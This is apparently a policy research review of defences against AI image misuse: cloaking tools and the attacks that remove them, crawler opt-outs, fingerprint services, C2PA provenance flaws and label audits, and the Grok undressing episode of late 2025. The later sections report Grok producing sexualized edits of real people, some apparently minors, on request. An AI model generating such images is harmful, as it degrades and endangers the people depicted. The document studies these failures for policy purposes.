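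The Chicago experiments suggest that if a model's training data has 240,000 clean pictures for a word, it might take nearly 5,000 poisoned ones to corrupt what the model learns about that word. A developer that screened those 5,000 at LightShed's detection rate would expect to miss one.

Zhao's team could accept a developer detecting poisoned pictures and discarding them. But LightShed, a program by Foerster and colleagues, also cleans the pictures so that the developer can train on them. Foerster and colleagues tested it in a laboratory, which doesn't show whether any company cleans pictures this way. They release the code only on request and for research.

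Some artists apply both of the Chicago tools, Glaze and Nightshade, to the same picture, which may make the protection easier to detect. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) found in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that the changes each tool makes are consistently detectable, and more so when one tool is applied after the other.

Artists need cloaking software that is free and easy to get, but attackers can download it too and study what it does. Although Glaze's source code was private, Hönig and colleagues tested attacks on it using the public Windows program.

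### General-purpose models in 2026

The earlier attacks took some expertise to design. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, a team led from Virginia Tech (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) asked whether someone copying protected pictures still needs any. They took image models that anyone can download or pay to use and applied them in the same general way to every protected picture, without knowing how the protection worked.

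They ran eight case studies covering six protection schemes, most of which had been published at leading conferences in 2025 or defeated there by specialized attacks. The general-purpose models got past the protection in all eight, and they outperformed the specialized attack in the four studies that included one for comparison. Participants in a user study of Mist also rated the resulting pictures as high in quality and faithful to the original style.

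Only four of the eight studies concerned cloaks, and one of those cloaks protects faces against an older type of generator. Three other studies dealt with watermarks and one with marks for tracing pictures used to adapt a model. None of the studies covered VOID, a 2026 cloak that makes the editing process break down, so it may hold up better. Its developers report that it survived the removal attempts they tried, and the developers of Glaze reported much the same about their cloak in 2023.

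Larger and newer models removed protections better than older ones. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen two protection schemes to resist their own attack, but the attack still removed the protections.

### Why time favors the copier

Pleimling and colleagues point out that the defender "has only one chance to protect the images." The artist has to choose her cloak when she posts a picture, but the copier can save it and choose his method years later, when he knows which cloak she used and has better models. If she replaces the picture on her website with a more strongly cloaked version, he still has the old one, and so may an internet archive.

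The risk that a cloak will be defeated accumulates over the years. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-five chance that somebody publishes a method for defeating a particular cloak. The cloak would have an 80% chance of lasting one year, a 33% chance of lasting five, and an 11% chance of lasting ten. Glaze's real record may be worse, since researchers published attacks on it in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Hönig and colleagues note that their most successful methods used only techniques that existed before the tools came out, so some copiers may never have had to wait for a new method.

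How much it matters that a cloak later fails depends on how long the picture stays useful to someone who wants to misuse it. An illustrator who competes for commissions this year benefits somewhat from a cloak that fails next year, especially if her style keeps changing. But a student's graduation photograph can be used to make a fake nude for as long as people recognize her face.

### The dispute over "a false sense of security"

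Hönig and colleagues concluded that the tools they tested "only provide a false sense of security". They worried that artists who trust a cloak will post work they would otherwise have withheld, leaving them worse off than if they had used no cloak. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) reports that the LightShed team made the same criticism a year later. Cloaks also reduce image quality somewhat.

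In a reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. However, the team argued that removing the cloak often destroys details of the artwork too, particularly in faces and textured or high-contrast pictures. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the Glaze team added that it produced better pictures than the team's own reconstruction of the attack.

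The larger disagreement was about whether imperfect tools are worth releasing. The Glaze team compared cloaks to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The team wrote that artists suffer real harm every day, and that most understand they will have to update their tools and cloak their pictures again. It also accused its critics of holding that imperfect protection is worse than none. This slightly overstates the position of Hönig and colleagues, who warned that insecure tools may leave artists worse off and asked for alternatives.

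The comparison with firewalls is partly right, because many intruders give up at the first obstacle and many copiers may do the same. But a firewall update protects everything behind the firewall, including old files, while an updated cloak protects only copies downloaded after the update. Pleimling and colleagues have also weakened the argument that copiers will give up, because defeating several of these protections no longer takes much effort.

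The dispute is about how copiers behave, so better laboratory attacks won't settle it. In all of these tests, researchers acted as the copiers. To find out whether cloaks deter anybody, researchers would have to study people who actually copy artists' styles and measure how many come across cloaked pictures, how many try to remove the cloaks, and how many move on to an easier target. If a high proportion gave up, that would support the Glaze team even if every cloak can be broken.

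The claim about false security also needs evidence on whether artists who use Glaze take more risks. The Glaze team could test this through WebGlaze, the browser version, which has at times had a long waiting list. The team could admit some applicants at random several months before the others, then compare how much work each group posted and how often imitations appeared. If the artists with early access posted much more and saw no fewer imitations, the critics would be right.

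The evidence so far is only suggestive. Many of the artists who told Liu and colleagues that they had taken measures against AI had posted less or switched to lower resolutions, as people would if they didn't expect any one tool to solve the problem. But these may not have been the same artists who used Glaze. Artists can also choose a tool they know to be weak. Most of those who first learned from the survey about robots.txt, a file used to ask crawlers to stay away, doubted that AI companies would respect it. Even so, 47% of all the artists had adopted it or were interested in doing so. Five artists thought a mechanism for blocking crawlers could at least serve as evidence in a legal case.

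The tests so far support the critics on the technical question, since an artist can't rely on a cloak against someone who tries to remove it. They don't show that artists would be better off without one. Still, it would be hard to blame an artist who hadn't cloaked her work for an imitation that a cloak might not have stopped.

### How many artists use cloaks

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Of these, 169 (83%) had taken some measure in response to AI art, and 71% of those 169 had used Glaze. That is about 120 people, or 59% of everyone surveyed, which seems high for a security tool that is slow to run and visibly alters some pictures.

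The figure almost certainly overstates use among artists in general. The team found participants through artists' social circles and professional networks, including private chat groups, and asked them to pass the survey on. People in such groups are more likely than other artists to have heard of Glaze and to know someone who uses it. Two of the researchers, Zhao and Shawn Shan, helped create Glaze, so the team's contacts may have included many of its supporters. More than half of the participants lived in North America. The figure also doesn't measure how many of their pictures these artists cloaked.

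Downloads suggest a much larger number of users and show that interest is wide, but they can't be converted into a number of protected artists or pictures. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total, and the LightShed team's website gives the figure as 8.8 million. An artist who installed both programs and updated each three times would account for eight downloads, and someone who installed Glaze, found it too slow and deleted it would still count once. WebGlaze users don't need to download anything, so the total may leave them out.

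*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly all of them disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. The survey did not measure how many used cloaks, and the researchers wrote that patterns in the use of Glaze, Nightshade and tools against facial recognition "remain understudied".

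In their survey, 80% of artists believed they were competing with generative AI, and 54% said it had reduced their income. Much of this competition may come from clients who accept a generic picture and have no interest in imitating a particular artist. No improvement to Glaze or other cloaking tools would stop these clients from using AI.

### One switch on Squarespace

Artists' use of opt-outs is easier to measure, because anyone can read a website's robots.txt file. Liu and colleagues collected 1,182 artists' websites from the member directories of two American professional associations. Their data records what artists did and doesn't depend on who chose to answer a survey.

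The website host Squarespace offers a single switch that adds ten AI crawlers to a site's robots.txt file. Of the 293 artists in the sample who used Squarespace, 49 (17%) had turned it on. In the survey, 59% of artists had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of those artists said they would be likely or very likely to adopt it.

These were different groups of artists, so the gap between 75% and 17% doesn't measure how many people failed to act on their intentions. Some of the Squarespace users may welcome crawlers. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat enthusiasm in a survey as a forecast. Liu and colleagues suspect that many artists don't know about the switch or don't understand it. The wording on the switch also invites misplaced trust. Squarespace tells users that their site "won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only makes a request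 that crawlers can ignore.

Of 38 surveyed artists who had their own websites and already knew about robots.txt, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

Hosting companies' choices made far more difference than artists' choices did. ArtStation doesn't let artists edit robots.txt, and none of its sites in the sample used the file to ask AI crawlers to stay away, although the company does give all automated visitors a test meant to tell people from software. Paid Wix customers can edit the file, but none had. Carbonmade, a small host with 1.5% of the sites, excludes two major crawlers by default, so all its artists had at least that much protection, whether or not they had heard of robots.txt.

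### Hardware, queues and artists who stop posting

Some artists can't run cloaking software on their own devices. According to the Glaze website, the Chicago team designed Glaze for artists with desktop computers, then learned that many had older machines without a suitable graphics processor or worked mainly on tablets and phones. The team built WebGlaze, a web version, for them in August 2023. It still directs people to WebGlaze if they use a Mac, an older PC or one of several common graphics cards. Version 2.2 of the Windows program added support for a newer generation of graphics cards, according to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

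WebGlaze is free, but artists have to ask the team for an invitation. The team excludes anyone who uses generative AI, and each user has a daily and a weekly limit. Requests surged when Meta announced plans to train AI on its users' data, and The Decoder's *Demand for Glaze's AI art protection soars* reported that artists sometimes waited weeks or months while the team checked each applicant by hand. Any pictures they posted during the wait were uncloaked unless they had another way to cloak them. A university laboratory can't easily serve everyone who might need protection.

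Some artists protect themselves by not posting. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. One had stopped putting art online and now shared it only "person to person". That works against any current or future model, but the artist loses the audience that Glaze was meant to preserve. The same artist worried that a company might be collecting pictures from a blog they had forgotten about since 2013, and cloaking could no longer protect those pictures.

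Another participant had seen fan fiction writers ask at the top of the page that their stories not be used for AI training, and doubted that these requests would stop anyone. A third was excited about poisoning tools, mostly because a corrupted model might produce strange and interesting pictures. The interviews took place between March and May 2024, and only one of the 15 artists made a living mainly from art, so they provide little evidence about professional practice in 2026.

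### Photographs of ordinary people

None of these surveys and measurements covers people who cloak photographs of themselves. The 59% figure for Glaze concerns artists and their artworks, and the download counts are for artists' tools. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many students, teachers or parents cloak photographs before posting them.

The number is probably small. Artists know that their portfolios are valuable and that people copy them, but someone who posts a graduation photograph may never have considered that a classmate could misuse it. WebGlaze accepts only artists, and Glaze disguises a style, which does not stop someone from editing a face. VOID is meant for photographs of people, but it is slow even on a data-center processor. A person would also have to cloak every photograph, including those that friends and employers post.

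A phone maker or social network could cloak pictures automatically, so users would not need to know about cloaking. Taylor and colleagues suggest that platforms do this for uploads, much as some already remove location data from them. But the platform would then be taking the precaution instead of the individual, and the cloaks would still have to work against newer models.

### Fingerprints instead of cloaks

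Two free services let individuals protect themselves without relying on fooling an AI model. StopNCII, which a British charity launched in 2021, is for adults. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs Take It Down, for pictures of people who were under 18 at the time. The service opened to the public in early 2023 and is separate from the 2025 law of the same name.

The person in an intimate picture selects the file on her own phone or computer, and the service's software calculates a fingerprint of it there. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies then compare it with the pictures on their services and can block or remove matches. She doesn't have to send the picture to a stranger or write to each company separately.

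In September 2024, Microsoft said it had used StopNCII's fingerprints to act on 268,899 images in its Bing search engine, more than anyone could have reported by hand. Many of those images may be copies of the same few files, so the figure doesn't show how many people the service helped. It also doesn't show how often the pictures reappeared elsewhere.

These services avoid the worst weakness of cloaks, which is that an artist has to guess what future models will be able to do. A fingerprint only has to match a picture that already exists, and if companies adopt a better kind of fingerprint, the person can resubmit the original picture. Someone can alter the file to defeat the match, but he has to do it for every platform that checks the list, and having saved the picture years ago doesn't help him.

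The services are much less useful against generated pictures. The student can't submit a fingerprint of a fake nude she has never seen, and a fingerprint of her graduation photograph won't match the fake her classmate makes from it. Once she finds the fake, she can list it, but that won't stop the next one he generates. The lists also have no effect on pictures sent through encrypted messages or on companies that don't take part, and a "nudify" site has no reason to join.

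## Whether C2PA has been adopted and whether labels protect people

StopNCII can help a victim as soon as one platform checks its list. Provenance labels depend on more companies. The maker of the camera or generator has to attach a signed manifest, every program and website that handles the file has to preserve it, and the platform that displays the picture has to read it and show viewers a label. A company can belong to C2PA without taking any of these steps.

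The coalition is large. C2PA counted more than 300 organizations, institutions and individuals in September 2025, and Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* puts the number at over 6,000 by including affiliates. OpenAI joined the steering committee in May 2024, according to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining too, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Meta also has a seat, but when Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested its image generator in March 2026, Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to the output.

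### Cameras, editing software and generators

Photoshop and some cameras from Nikon, Leica and Sony can attach manifests (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*). Google's Pixel 10 Pro also signs its photographs. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, a feature for the iPhone 18 Pro that signs a photograph's pixels at capture.

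In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomed Apple's announcement. He runs the human rights organization WITNESS, which began building tools for trustworthy photographs about 15 years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. He thinks WITNESS was too early when it approached Apple around 2016.

Most phones and cameras in use don't sign what they record, and California's rules for makers of capture devices don't start until 2028. Microsoft warns that a conventional offline camera can't produce a record that warrants high confidence. It recommends signing in a protected part of the hardware, where the owner can't interfere.

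Marking was patchy among AI image generators before the law required it. A survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found that only 38% of generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labeling. The share of AI pictures with a mark could be much higher or lower than 38%, because a few companies probably make a large share of all AI pictures.

The marking duties in California and the EU began to apply on August 2, 2026. Soon afterwards, Indicator and WITNESS looked for the public detection tools that 13 companies were supposed to offer. All 13 had enough monthly traffic for California's law to cover them, and they included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector.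 Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator. A company with a poor detector may still have marked its images properly, but the public can't benefit from marks it can't reliably read.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, found manifests in 0.22% of the website images it sampled on July 1, 2026 (15 of 6,845), according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Most of the sites with signed images were news outlets, in countries such as Kyrgyzstan, Chad and Nepal. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share is 0.16%.

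IPTC doesn't explain how it chose the sites, so its figure is not an estimate for the whole web. The figure also doesn't show whether the other pictures were never signed or lost their manifests before publication. Still, it is very low for the industry that perhaps has the most to gain from proving its pictures are authentic. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any.

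### Two audits of five platforms

In its first audit, from October 2025, Indicator spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest labeled the highest share of images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only the videos made with its own tool.

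For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. IPTC then published an analysis of which platforms recognized which company's output.

| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
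| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | About 33% | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some images from Meta |

Many of the failures occurred because platforms did not check or could not read the metadata that identified a picture as AI-made. All three generators use the same IPTC vocabulary for this, but Google and OpenAI write it in a C2PA manifest, while Meta writes it in the ordinary metadata that photographers have long used for captions and credits. LinkedIn checks only the manifest, and Instagram apparently checks only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest checks both, but it could read only OpenAI's manifests because Google used a different version of the C2PA standard with a more complex structure. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected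 whether a post got a label.

Companies can fix faults like these with existing technology. IPTC recommends that generators write the statement in both places. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, said platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

YouTube's result is harder to excuse because, if the three generators supplied equal shares of the test material, YouTube must have missed about half of what came from Google, its owner.

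Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and that Google was attaching manifests more consistently. The two audits used different mixes of tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both were easy tests because they used content from well-known companies that had promised to mark it. Platforms probably label a smaller share of deceptive fakes, because their makers can pick a generator that leaves no mark.

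By mid-October 2026, Indicator had not published a third audit of the platforms, but two companies had announced changes. TikTok joined the steering committee and said it would expand its detection of AI content. Google's messaging app began to display Content Credentials on Android phones, as Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*. To see them, a user has to press and hold the picture, tap "Info", and look for a section called "How this was made". People who already suspect a picture may do that, but people who don't suspect it need a warning most.

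### Why each company waits for the others

The benefit of signing more AI pictures depends on how many of the records platforms keep and display. In a hypothetical example, if generators sign 20% of AI pictures and platforms keep and display the record for 30% of those, viewers see a label on 6% of AI pictures. Doubling the signing rate to 40% raises the labeled share to 12%, a gain of six percentage points. If platforms displayed 90% of the records instead, the same doubling would raise the share from 18% to 36%, a gain of 18 points. Similarly, better display by platforms helps little when few pictures arrive with a record.

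A camera maker may therefore put off the expense of signing photographs until news sites display the signatures, while news sites wait for signed photographs. Coordination is easier when one company controls several stages. TikTok, for example, could label videos from its own tool before it could label those from other companies' tools. But Google and Meta each own both a generator and a platform, and in the first audit they still failed to label much of their own generators' output, so poor coordination can't be the only reason labels are missing.

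Social networks also break manifests when they routinely resize and compress files, so the record may rarely reach viewers even if a developer signs every file correctly. Watermarks that point to a stored copy of the record help only if someone maintains the store and platforms check it.

After the first audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record but told Indicator privately that labeling was a work in progress and would improve. They did not dispute the findings. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main figures behind C2PA, said many platforms read the manifests but sometimes use them only internally. He expected more platforms to show the information to users within months. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at UC Berkeley, concluded that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Claire Leibowicz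 of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, asked companies to name any real technical obstacles so that others could help solve them.

Platforms have one good reason to be cautious about labels. Labels can offend honest users by implying that AI made their work, and a platform that labels nothing gets fewer complaints about this. In 2024, photographers complained that Instagram had put "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

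A law can end the waiting by giving all the parties duties at about the same time. California's platform rules start in January 2027, five months after the duties on developers, and a large platform that ignores C2PA manifests will find it hard to comply. David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, said the second audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The audits are good evidence for his claim, at least up to March 2026.

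### Records that validate and still mislead

Wider adoption will help more if people can trust the records. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member at the US National Security Agency. They analyzed the protocols mathematically, tested the software that checks manifests, and examined C2PA's product certification program. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

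Adam Horshack showed that he could get a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image as if the camera had taken it. In November 2025, Nikon responded by revoking the camera's certificate, the credential that software uses to verify its signatures. More than six months later, a checking tool from Adobe still reported the signature on an AI image as valid, while another tool that C2PA had certified reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, because C2PA makes checking for revocation optional, partly to protect privacy.

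The team also found that an attacker could replace a manifest's time stamp without detection, because the time stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time stamp. C2PA's defense against people who recycle old footage relies on comparing time stamps, so this flaw weakens it.

Another weakness comes from a privacy feature. A signer can exclude part of a file from the hash so that somebody can later delete details such as the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from the phone, a certified tool accepted the file and displayed the false location.

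Manifests can also fail without an attack. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team attributes such failures to expired certificates and notes that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply, but in September 2025 it answered earlier criticisms, some of which overlap with these. It pointed out that its certificates use a technology that has secured websites and documents for decades. It said a manifest can stay valid after its certificate expires if the signer adds a trusted time stamp beforehand. It also distinguished its specifications from the products that implement them, and said it would hold product makers to the rules through its certification program.

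These answers address only part of the problem. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound but object to how C2PA has put it together. The specification itself makes the revocation check optional, so C2PA can't blame that weakness on careless product makers. The team also says certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without anyone examining the source code. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard, in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining suggestions.

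A forger may not need to exploit any of these weaknesses, because the standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion and gave each an invisible watermark that identified it as AI-made. They then attached manifests that listed only an edit in a photo program. The manifests passed the cryptographic checks and the watermarks were still readable, so each file contained two valid but contradictory signals. The team had signed the files with certificates it made itself, so software that checks C2PA's trust list would presumably have shown a warning about an unknown signer. To avoid that warning, a forger would need a trusted program that signs whatever a user imports.

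Nemecek and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, a program that reads both signals and compares them. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including cropped and compressed ones. The researchers knew of no platform that makes this comparison.

Microsoft is also concerned about attacks that make a real picture look synthetic. For instance, a politician's aide could use an AI editor to change a patch of sky in an embarrassing but genuine photograph, then post the result. The editor would accurately record that AI had altered the picture, but if a platform reduced this record to a short "AI" label, the politician could more easily dismiss the photograph as a fake. Microsoft suggests showing viewers which part of a picture was edited, and attaching a watermark linked to the manifest so that the full record is harder to lose. It advises against relying on visible watermarks alone, since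 people may believe a forged one.

Mistakes by a detector can have the same effect as attacks. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this. Politicians have a reason to deny using AI, but Full Fact also judged that the images appeared real. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate.

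### What signing can reveal about honest people

The scheme can also expose people who have never used AI. In August 2026, Masnick retold a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require editing software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes those details into its manifests, the footage could reveal who she is.

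To prevent this, C2PA's rules call for creators to choose whether to include identifying details, and they let people remove some kinds of information later. But World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that people can't remove every kind, and that companies that build C2PA into products may not follow the privacy guidance. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms acknowledges that governments might misuse the system. NCC Group's *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* describes journalists, activists and displaced people as particularly exposed to surveillance.

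People may trust a picture or video less if its manifest is missing, so a witness to police violence may have to choose between stripping the manifest to protect herself and keeping it so that viewers trust her video. If camera signatures become common, the pressure to keep them on will grow.

The privacy problem is much smaller for generators than for cameras. For an AI label, a manifest only needs to record which company's model made a picture and need not name the user. Legislators could therefore require marks on generated media and leave camera signatures voluntary, although people would then have less help proving that a real recording is real.

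### What viewers do when they see a label

In a 2024 survey, 82% of Canadian residents wanted platforms to label synthetic media. *Human or AI?*, by Lockhart and Tessono (2025), tested the effects of such labels. The 2,472 participants installed a browser extension that rebuilt the first 50 posts of their own Facebook feeds and inserted two AI-generated posts. One group saw these posts without a label, another saw a small label at the top of each, and the third saw a screen that covered each post until they removed it. Participants scrolled as they normally would and then answered questions.

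The small label had no meaningful effect on any outcome measured. The full-screen label reduced the share of people who remembered seeing one post from 46% to 39%, and the other from 67% to 43%. But people who saw the posts were equally likely to believe them and to say they would share them, whichever label they had seen.

A full-screen label therefore seems to work by reducing the number of people who see a post. That may be useful, since a post that a third fewer people see should also get fewer shares, but lawmakers who require labels usually want them to inform the public. No platform the researchers looked at used such a screen for AI content. A platform that did would make harmless AI pictures as hard to view as deceptive ones.

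The experiment has some weaknesses. People who removed the screen chose to look, so they may have differed from those who saw the post without a label, which could hide an effect on belief. The experiment counted participants as having seen a post if they remembered it. Participants also used desktop computers, while many people scroll through social media on phones.

More detailed labels might not help much either. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, six AI images with three kinds of labels. The shortest label said only that the image was AI-generated. The longest also described the image, named the model and warned that the image might not show real events accurately. Participants found the longest label clearer and more informative, but it didn't change how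 believable they found the images or how likely they were to like or share them. Every AI image had a label, so the results don't show whether a label is better than none.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging, and the wording of the labels may explain some of the difference. Lockhart and Tessono describe one in which 1,500 people saw false claims about the war in Ukraine. A footnote warning reduced engagement with the posts about as much as a blurred screen did. In another, across five countries, people understood "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that content was misleading. They understood "AI-generated" to describe how the content was made, but the label did not lead them to ask whether it was true.

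Automatic labels are limited because a manifest can support the label "AI-generated" but can't show that a picture misleads anyone. To label a fake recording of a candidate "manipulated" without also labeling a cartoon of a cat that way, a platform would need a person or another system to judge the content. That is slower and more expensive than reading metadata, and users would dispute more of the decisions.

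Partial labeling may also lead viewers to trust whatever has no label, as the senator who introduced California's SB 1000 argued. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that incomplete labeling could have unexpected effects on trust online. Neither the Canadian experiment nor the student one tested whether partial labeling makes people trust unlabeled posts more. Researchers could test this fairly easily by labeling only some of the AI posts in a feed and asking people how much they trust the rest.

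### Labels on intimate images

A label helps least when a student's classmate has made a nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. The label could still help her if a future employer finds the picture and knows nothing else about her.

A full-screen warning would probably deter fewer people from viewing a nude picture of a classmate than it did from viewing the posts in the Canadian study. Participants in that study were scrolling past posts about public affairs, such as one on the House of Commons, and many had no strong reason to see what the warning covered. Classmates who hear about a nude picture of someone they know may be curious enough to click, and a warning could even help them find it.

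The picture is also unlikely to have a label, since the operator of a "nudify" site has little reason to attach a manifest. Strangers who expect AI pictures to be labeled may then be more inclined to think this one is real, which would leave her worse off than if platforms labeled nothing.

Provenance data that survives could help the student in other ways. The police might learn from a manifest which company's generator made the picture and ask that company for its records. A platform could also check the manifest before publishing an upload. If it records that AI made or altered a sexual image of a recognizable person, the platform could hold the image back until the uploader provides evidence of consent. Adult performers who use AI tools to edit their own pictures would then have to prove their consent repeatedly, and some might move to a less careful site. For the student, though, this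 delay would help far more than a label, because her classmates would not see the picture in the meantime.

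## Whether safeguards stop misuse or move it to other models

If a platform blocks a sexual fake of a student at upload, classmates don't see it there, but the boy who made it still has it. An image generator that refuses his request can keep him from getting the image, unless he makes it with another one. Displacement is the share of blocked misusers who succeed with another tool. If a safeguard blocks 1,000 people and 300 succeed elsewhere, displacement is 30% and the safeguard has stopped 700. At 95% displacement, it would have stopped only 50.

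Grok is a good case to study because one company controlled both the generator and the social network. The @Grok account also posted its pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

In August 2025 Grok's developer, xAI, introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. On X, anyone could tag @Grok under another person's photograph and ask for an edit, and the account would reply publicly with the result. During December, more and more users asked it to undress people, often by asking for them to be shown in a bikini.

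Reuters counted at least 102 requests for bikini edits in ten minutes on January 2, according to Valverde's *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* (2026). That rate equals about 14,700 requests a day, but ten minutes at the height of a craze is a poor basis for a daily estimate.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers a longer period, from November 2025 to April 1, 2026. It used a social media monitoring tool and found over 428,000 posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from the end of December to January 11. The count includes requests that Grok refused.

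*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 23,000 sexualized pictures of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

Between December 25 and January 1, AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking @Grok for images and 20,000 images from the account, without filtering by content. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not all of them were in minimal attire. Users did not need any tricks to get the images. Of the mentions of @Grok, 95% were replies to other people's posts.

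X restricted the account in two stages. On January 9 it limited image generation to paying subscribers, so anyone who misused the feature had a payment method on record. AI Forensics objected that X was making money from the feature instead of removing it.

On January 14, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In places where such pictures are illegal, X also blocked users from creating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026). People can often get around a location-based block by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country.

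### What the fall in Grok's output can prove

By January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the @Grok images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire, down from about 53%. If the account was still producing as many images as before, the number of such pictures would have fallen by more than 80%.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found over 33,000 requests in February and over 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped producing what people asked for. Together with the before-and-after comparison, these figures are good evidence that X's restrictions worked on the @Grok account and that users hadn't simply lost interest. With the comparison alone, the bikini craze might have faded by itself, or the bad publicity might have put people off.

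The comparison can't show which restriction caused the fall. The second sample came from the days just before and during X's announcement of the editing block, so the limit to subscribers or an unannounced filter may explain much of the fall. Subscribers had made 22% of the images before January 9. If they had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the limit would have cut the total number of images by 78%. It would have reduced the share showing minimal attire only if subscribers requested such images less often than other users.

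AI Forensics also measured what people in the pictures were wearing but not whether they had consented, and some of them may have asked for the edits themselves. Its figures on minimal attire cover only the account on X.

### The separate Grok app

If @Grok refused a request, the user could open Grok's own website or app, where the Imagine feature made far more explicit pictures and videos. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some showed political figures or people who might have been minors. On January 20, six days after X's announcement, people could still use Grok to make sexualized images of individuals.

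AI Forensics gives no earlier figure for the app, so its brief doesn't show that users moved there from X, only that they could have done so without leaving the company's products. The group blames a gap in EU law. The Digital Services Act covers X but did not cover Grok's website and apps, so the company could restrict Grok on X without restricting it there.

X was also slow to remove images that Grok had already made. In late March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found sexualized images from December on the platform.

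### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and on January 8 the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day, and the Philippines soon followed. California's attorney general began an investigation of xAI on January 14.

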